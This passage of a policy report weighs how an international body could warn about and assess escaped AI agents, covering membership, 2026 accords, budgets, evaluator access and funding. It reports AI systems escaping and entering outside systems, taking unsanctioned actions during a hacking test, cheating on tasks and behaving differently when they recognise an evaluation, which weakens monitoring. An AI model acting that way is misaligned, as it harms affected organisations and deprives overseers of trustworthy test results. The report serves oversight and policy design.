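The 95% and 30% are illustrations, not estimates, and independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods, so they may well share flaws. If all ten states succeeded or failed together, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be 95% rather than 60%. Competition could make the odds worse than those in the table, since each new developer puts pressure on the others to cut corners. But an escape in one country is not automatically a disaster for all, as the quick recovery at Hugging Face showed.

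The formula is still useful for deciding whom to admit. If two states are 99% reliable and a third is only 70% reliable, the chance that none of them fails is 69%. Making the two careful states perfect raises it to 70%, but making the careless one 95% reliable raises it to 93%. A club of careful, friendly states that leaves out a careless developer state therefore focuses on the states where improvement helps least.

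Leaving out the major powers makes a club less effective at preventing catastrophe, even if they are no less careful than anyone else. If three states develop AI and each has an independent 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all three avoid it is 86%. A club that included only Britain and eliminated its risk would raise that overall chance to 90%, while a club that brought all three states up to 99% would raise it to 97%.

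As more states develop frontier models, each must become safer to keep the total risk the same. If three states each have a 95% chance of avoiding failure, the chance that all three avoid it is about 86%. Ten states would each need about a 98.5% chance to match that, which means cutting their chance of failure from 5% to 1.5%. The club should therefore tighten its standards for all members as it grows. Excluding a new developer state does not remove its risk, so the club should invite any state that hosts a frontier developer.

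### What a club does better

Small groups can usually agree faster, and they can start without waiting for governments that have no view on frontier AI. Still, the Network took longer to finish one best-practice document than the UN's 193 members took to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. The tasks were different, but a club whose members disagree about substance can be slower than a large assembly that only has to approve procedure.

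Secrecy is a better reason for a club, since a company will hand over the logs of an attack more readily to three testing offices than to 193 governments. But most governments only need to know which addresses to block and which passwords to cancel. Computer security teams already separate these two kinds of information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the forum FIRST maintains. A red label restricts information to the people in the conversation, amber and green allow wider sharing, and "clear" means anyone may publish it.

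States that host AI developers have the most at stake in the industry and the authority to control it, but that stake also gives them a reason to play down incidents. Australia had no part in building the agent that entered its Medicare portal, yet it was the country that most needed an early warning. If only developer states were members, no member would share that interest in early warning.

### What universal membership does better

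Everyone bears the risk, so there is a strong moral case for giving everyone a say, though not necessarily in every decision. Airline passengers, for example, have an interest in air safety but do not vote on where investigators look. A country without AI developers can fairly demand prompt warning, a chance to report what it sees and a way to complain when the system fails it.

Wider membership also makes a warning seem less like the view of a Western club. Bodies open to every state still face suspicion when a powerful state dislikes their findings, as the OPCW did over Syria, but they have more member states to defend them.

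Developers could also move to a state outside the club. Data centres need power, chips and engineers, so a leading company can't move quickly, but a smaller operator running a copied model could. Universal membership would not solve this by itself. Nearly every seafaring country belongs to the International Maritime Organization, yet shipowners still register their vessels in countries that enforce the rules loosely. In 1982, a smaller group of 14 European maritime authorities agreed to enforce the rules themselves by inspecting foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag the ships flew.

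### Three groupings in the autumn of 2026

Governments and companies formed three groups within two months. These groups show what their members are willing to promise, though none of them is a designated body.

The first was the September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It started on 21 September with 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) credits Finland's president and Norway's prime minister with the initiative. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission, and Komaitis later put the number at more than 30.

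Most ambitiously, it asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would partly fulfil the duty to convene and bring governments together before any harm occurred. But a model would probably cross such a threshold in the United States or China, which were not on the first list, and the signatories did not say who would measure the model's capabilities. The institution would also have no stated duty to warn anyone about an agent that had already escaped.

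The second was the White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Each company is to have internal controls, outside audits and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord.

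The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. By 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

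| | September Call | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September | United States | Six on 9 November, nine on 10 November |
| Companies | None | Six, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Ten on 9 November, nine on 10 November |
| Main content | Testing before release, and a possible new institution | Internal controls and outside audits | Common evaluations and shutdown mechanisms |
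| Who would learn of problems | Other governments, through shared incident reports | A committee of each company's own board | Governments and companies, through channels still to be designed |

The Paris Call comes closest to dealing with loss of control. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", which would cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's. But the promise applies only to operations "within their control", so it does not help once an agent has copied itself to somebody else's server. Signatories also supported rapid alert systems and sharing timely information about "AI control incidents", and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

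On a permanent arrangement, they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text also differs slightly between versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. The Call contains no common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth.

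Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although their own government did not, something the September Call could not achieve. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, so the US government was at least following them. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord. Companies can therefore join an international arrangement before their home state does, but they can also leave whenever they want, and no regulator at home will make them stay.

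### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The signatories of the White House accord agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But the accord is domestic and relies mostly on the companies. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

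*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, supports cooperation among like-minded nations but says that many international efforts have promoted burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence. One of its policy headings is about countering that influence in international bodies.

China's documents suggest that it prefers an open body to a club. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai.

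The American text favours a club without China, while the Chinese text favours a universal body in which the United States would be one member among many. The two governments' documents are closer on the danger itself. The American plan calls for research on controlling AI systems, and China's official AI safety framework of September 2024 warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans.

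China also objects to clubs less firmly in practice than in its declarations, and it seems to resist only those built to exclude it. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU, and it belongs to several selective bodies that it did not found.

### A club that presses outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the clearest example of a club that changed the behaviour of states outside it. The G7 created it in Paris in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 15 rich countries and the European Commission as members, and wrote 40 recommendations within a year. Like the Financial Stability Board, it has no founding treaty. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through nine regional bodies.

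The pressure works in steps:

1. Assessors from other countries check a country's laws and how well it enforces them.
2. A country with serious gaps normally gets about a year to start closing them.
3. If it makes too little progress, it goes on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan and deadlines.
4. If it still fails, or refuses to cooperate, it can go on the "black list". Members then tell their banks to treat its transactions with extra suspicion or, in the worst cases, to restrict them.

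In June 2000 the task force published its first list, naming 15 countries and territories. One was Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people that had licensed some 400 banks with no real offices. In December 2001 the task force called for countermeasures against Nauru, which abolished the shell banks and came off the list in 2005. Russia, also on the first list, passed new laws, came off in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. China joined in 2007.

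Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it goes on the grey list. It is much less certain whether the rules have reduced crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies money-laundering controls, estimated in 2020 that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Countries can pass the laws assessors want without catching many criminals, just as a state could open an AI office that never examines a model. Some governments have also used the rules on terrorist financing as a pretext for restricting charities.

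The club has been gentler with the United States, its strongest member. In 2016 its assessors gave the country a failing grade for not requiring companies to reveal who really owns them, but the club never put it on a list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

For AI, this last case matters more than Nauru. The task force works because its members control the financial centres that outsiders need. An AI club could likewise refuse to sell chips or cloud services to a small state that let careless operators rent its data centres. The International AI Organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed would use trade in a similar way. But the United States controls most of those chips and services, so a club without it would have little to withhold. The Netherlands, which signed both the September Call and the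 Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but cutting off those machines would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan long before it affected a careless data centre.

A club on this model would be good at stopping future havens but bad at restraining today's largest developers. It couldn't put much pressure on other states unless the United States joined, and outsiders would see that pressure as just American policy unless China joined too.

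### A small core with open reporting

Based on the two halves of the weakest-link table, membership could be split by task. A small core of states could share sensitive evidence, while any state could send and receive warnings. The first core members could come from the Network, since several of its offices already test frontier models.

| Tier | Who can join | What they promise | What they receive |
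|---|---|---|---|
| Core | States that host a frontier developer or can help assess an escaped agent | To run the shared tests, report within 24 hours and share logs | Sensitive details and a part in each assessment |
| Reporting members | Any state | To keep a contact point open and report within 24 hours | Technical warnings and a vote on who heads the secretariat |
| Other states | No need to join | Nothing | Basic warnings, with advice on how to protect themselves |

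Tiered membership can become a lasting privilege for the states in the top tier. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, any UN member can join, but only the 12 original parties and states that do substantial research in Antarctica have a vote. About half of the nearly 60 parties now have one, so new states have been able to gain a vote. But the existing voters must agree to each addition, and in 2024 they could not agree on applications from Canada and Belarus. Members of an AI core should not have the power to block new members. The secretariat could invite a state as soon as a company there started training a frontier model, and the state would join by accepting the same duties as existing members. If the state refused, the secretariat would publish the refusal and keep sending the state basic warnings, because an attack on its systems could still spread.

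Members should have no veto over alerts, because the states most likely to want to block an alert would all be in the core. The draft remit for the Network also gives members no veto.

The United States and China could each start with limited participation. Either could keep a contact point open without sharing logs, recognising the other's regulators or accepting an inspector. China could join as a reporting member and move to the core later. Joining on the same terms as Kenya would answer China's complaint about exclusive groups.

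Even if both stayed away, the core could accept reports directly from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to help build reporting and early warning systems, and a named office with a telephone number would give them a way to act on that promise. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by 10 November, so the core would learn about their incidents mainly from the victims.

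## What money, staff and model access would the owner need?

Both the inner group of testers and the office that sends warnings would need a budget, and neither could judge an escaped agent without access to some of the information its developer has. Money is the easier part because existing bodies provide a rough guide to what inspectors, scientists and duty officers cost, while no international office has yet had a right to examine AI companies' unreleased models.

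### What comparable bodies spend

These figures are approximate, and the years differ.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (2025–26) | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Under £660,000 per technical employee |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year (2026) | A few dozen | Too uncertain to calculate |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) | 145 (July 2026) | Not comparable, because this was start-up money |
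| IAEA safeguards | €160 million (2024) | 900, with contractors | €180,000 |
| OPCW | €85 million (2024) | 500 | €170,000 |
| WHO's emergency work | $1.2 billion for 2024–25, without emergency appeals | Over 1,000 | Not comparable, because much of the money pays for work in the field |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | 9 million Swiss francs (2024) | A secretariat of about 13 | Not comparable, because the authors work unpaid |

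The nuclear and chemical inspectorates cost almost the same per head, so €180,000 is a reasonable figure for an international official with an office, travel and support. The British figure is much higher, partly because that budget also pays for computing, grants and other staff.

Private money has grown faster than some public budgets. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work, including regular assessments of loss-of-control risk, could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times what the American centre receives in a year.

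### Three estimated budgets

The smallest version of the owner would only watch and warn. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,600 of them after holidays, illness and training, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about 5.5 people. Two seats, one for a technical officer and one for contact with governments, take 11. Eight analysts, four liaison officers and translators, three lawyers, and four managers and support staff bring the total to 30.

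A body that also tested models would need perhaps 80 testers and engineers. A third version could send experts to help victims. It would employ another 48 people to keep two teams of eight on call, with three people sharing each position.

All the amounts below are estimates, and the inputs without a calculation are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | € million |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat staff | 30 × €180,000 | 5.4 |
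| Secure communications, translation and drills | Assumed | 2.0 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | 0.7 |
| Total to watch and warn | | 8.1 |
| Testers and engineers | 80 × €350,000 | 28.0 |
| Computing | 12 models × €1.5 million | 18.0 |
| Secure site and closed test networks | Assumed | 10.0 |
| Reserve | 10% of the three items above | 5.6 |
| Total to watch, warn and test | 8.1 + 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Response staff | 48 × €300,000 | 14.4 |
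| Missions | 12 × €250,000 | 3.0 |
| Contracts with private security firms | Assumed | 5.0 |
| Reserve | 10% of the three items above | 2.2 |
| Total with a response team | 69.7 + 24.6 | 94.3 |

The first budget is close to the climate panel's. The second is slightly below the British institute's (about €76 million at €1.15 to the pound), and the third is slightly above the OPCW's. These similarities suggest that the estimates are roughly the right size.

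Computing and technical pay are the least certain items. If testers cost twice as much and there were 24 models a year instead of 12, the testing body would need about €120 million. The owner could avoid most of this expense by leaving tests to national institutes, as the draft remit for the Network does. The owner's secretariat would then need only a few technical experts, and adding six would bring the first budget to a little over €10 million.

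The response team would probably be the worst value for money at first. It could not enter a developer's data centre without permission, so it would mainly help victims. Private security firms already do that for customers who can pay, so the team would matter most to countries with few such firms.

### Finding the people

The owner would need a mixture of skills that few people combine:

- running long tests on agents without letting them escape
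- reconstructing an attack from server logs
- interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model
- writing short, accurate warnings under pressure, in several languages
- knowing which ministry can order a company to act

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting staff. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while leading American developers often advertise salaries above $300,000 and add shares. An international body cannot match that pay, but it could offer posts of two or three years working on several companies' models, which no single company can provide. Such short posts would lead to high turnover.

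Security clearances would take longer to arrange, because only states can grant them. Britain normally expects five years' residence for its standard clearance and longer for the highest level. NATO lets each member vet its own citizens, but its members are allies. A body with Chinese and American staff could not expect either government to trust the other's vetting. It would do better to base its warnings on unclassified evidence and leave secret material with the national institutes.

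Governments will also expect fair recruitment. Under the UN Charter, competence comes first, but staff should also be recruited "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". The most experienced testers live in a few rich countries, so a strict quota could leave the night desk without anyone who can interpret a log. As a compromise, the body could split the duty desk between three cities in different time zones, such as Ottawa, Nairobi and Singapore. The desk would still need 11 people, but nobody would have to work nights and the body could train staff in each region.

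Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, since many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies and still own shares in them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

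The point about authority is hard to answer, but the one about independence is less clear-cut, because METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The owner should ban staff from holding shares in any AI developer and keep them off cases involving a recent employer. Banning all hiring from developers would exclude most of the people who know how their systems work.

### What each level of access can show

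Outside testers used to see little beyond the finished product. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a review of practice in 2024, reports that Google DeepMind shared only models with safety training in place and did not let testers retrain them. Each deeper level of access supports a different conclusion about loss of control.

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What stays unknown |
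|---|---|---|
| Public use | The model can do certain dangerous things | What it could do if its safeguards failed |
| Version without safeguards | What the model attempts when no filter stops it | How well the company's own controls work |
| Internal records | Whether agents have already escaped or avoided monitoring, and how staff reacted | Anything nobody recorded |
| Model weights | Whether the model's internal workings suggest that it recognises a test or hides something | The meaning of much of what goes on inside |
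| Unreleased models | Whether a danger exists before the public can use the model | How the next version will behave |

Testing a model without its safeguards can reveal behaviour that the public version would not show. The British institute turned off the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access for a hacking exercise. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between 11% and 35%, and it applies to an unusual set-up rather than ordinary use.

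Internal records can show what has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. It missed a fourth case, from January, which it found in August only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

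Preparing records for an outsider exposed an incident that the company's own search had missed. An owner would have to take a lot on trust, because an office with 30 staff could not read 481 million transcripts. It would depend on automated searches, perhaps run by a model from the company under examination.

Access to weights lets researchers examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers, but it is also the most dangerous access to grant, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The owner could reduce this danger by sending its researchers to the company instead of keeping copies. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes another approach, a trial of "double-blind" tests that run in cryptographically secure environments and are meant to keep each side's secrets from the other.

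Testers, like developers, need secrecy, because a developer that learns the test questions could train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an assessment unless both the tester and the model's owner have privacy.

### The models that companies keep

An owner that tested only released models would miss the most capable ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios) that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. The report draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

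OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, a rule requiring tests before release would never apply to those models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also start running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in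 this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the prototype's part in the attack supports the argument.

The owner could ask to test a model when the company first lets it run as an agent with access to real systems, because that is when it could first escape. The owner would not need to test every early version, of which there may be hundreds.

### Why access is not evidence

Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published as companies were promising such access, discusses how to make evaluation results useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

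Even a perfect test can prove only so much about rare events. Suppose that an agent tries to escape in a share p of its tasks, and that n independent tests find no attempt. The largest p that fits this result with 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of an attempt on any one task could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that performed a million tasks a day could make up to 3,000 attempts a day. More clean tests would lower that limit, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

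That assumption has become doubtful. The British institute AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

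A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, or behave better because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had said little about how such awareness changed the model's behaviour. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. If the same thing happened in a safety test, the result would understate the danger by a factor of about five.

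A model's written output does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model that can deceive and recognise tests might appear harmless until after release.

A model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. An assessor can compare tests with records of real use, make tests harder to tell from ordinary work, and examine the model's internal activity, but none of these fully solves the problem. According to cheema, Anthropic's study of internal activity found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. Such methods can detect the problem, but an assessor cannot learn from them what the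 model would have done if it had not treated the situation as a test.

These limits give the owner another reason to report only that its tests found no problem, never that a system is safe. OpenAI has also recommended that an evaluation report state the claim the test was meant to examine and the evidence that the result is valid.

### Agreements, powers and secrecy

Most outside testers work under voluntary agreements, which companies can shape or end. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own document to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

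METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This time the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Deeper access can therefore produce a report that outsiders are less able to check.

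A company could refuse to cooperate unless the owner had compulsory powers. The EU's AI Office has such powers over models on the EU market, but an international body would normally have to rely on a state's. A government could order a company to answer the owner's questions, or let the owner's staff accompany its own inspectors. The government could also exclude individual members of the owner's staff, as Iran did in 2023 with several experienced nuclear inspectors.

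Companies reasonably fear leaks, so the owner would need strict confidentiality rules. METR sorts information into six levels and refers to unreleased models by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex and a commission to settle disputes about breaches, and the OPCW's head can lift an employee's immunity after a serious breach. An AI mandate could give a similar commission the final say over redactions, so that companies could protect trade secrets without being able to conceal a model's escape.

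Staff who issue warnings need protection from lawsuits. A false alarm could cut a company's value by billions, and the threat of a lawsuit might make a duty officer hesitate. UN officials have immunity, which the Secretary-General can waive, for what they say and do in their official work. No treaty gives the Network's staff the same protection. The relevant US law covers only organisations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated. The owner would therefore need a host country that grants immunity by law, and even that might not prevent a lawsuit in California.

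People inside companies who talk to assessors also need protection. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

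Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

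Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less to an assessor. A mandate could reduce that uncertainty by listing what staff may tell the owner and forbidding companies to punish them for it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers within the company or to state or federal authorities, but it does not mention an international body.

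### Who pays?

International bodies usually raise money through compulsory dues. On the UN's scale for 2025–27, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If both stayed out, the other members would have to pay 72% more to keep the same budget. For a watch-and-warn secretariat, that would be about €3.4 million more in total, which they could easily afford, but for a body with a response team it would be almost €40 million more.

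Membership dues protect the body's independence because no donor chooses which work the money supports, but large members can pay late. Gifts raise money faster but let donors decide how the body spends it. Dues covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget in 2020–21, and in 2022 its members agreed to raise them gradually to half of the core budget. An AI body could accept gifts for training and for poorer members' travel, where a donor's preferences would do little harm, but refuse them for alerts and investigations.

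A levy on AI companies would make the companies that create the risk pay for monitoring it. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Under that cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, which would be a problem for an AI levy. Basing the levy on computing power or sales would avoid this. Meta and TikTok challenged the EU fee, and in 2025 a court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fee in the wrong kind of legal act.

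Companies must not gain influence by paying. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from industry fees. Every five years it renegotiates the main fees with companies, along with targets for how fast it reviews their products. Governments should instead set the AI levy by law, collect it themselves and pass it on to the owner without conditions. Even then, most of the money would come from a handful of companies, and a government that hosted them could stop the payments.

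Dues alone can cover the duty desk, so a levy could pay for tests and a response team. Humanitarian lead agencies may decline to act as a last resort when they lack funds. To remove that excuse, members could deposit a year's running costs, about €8 million, before the desk opened. If a large payer left, the desk could then keep sending warnings while members looked for a replacement.
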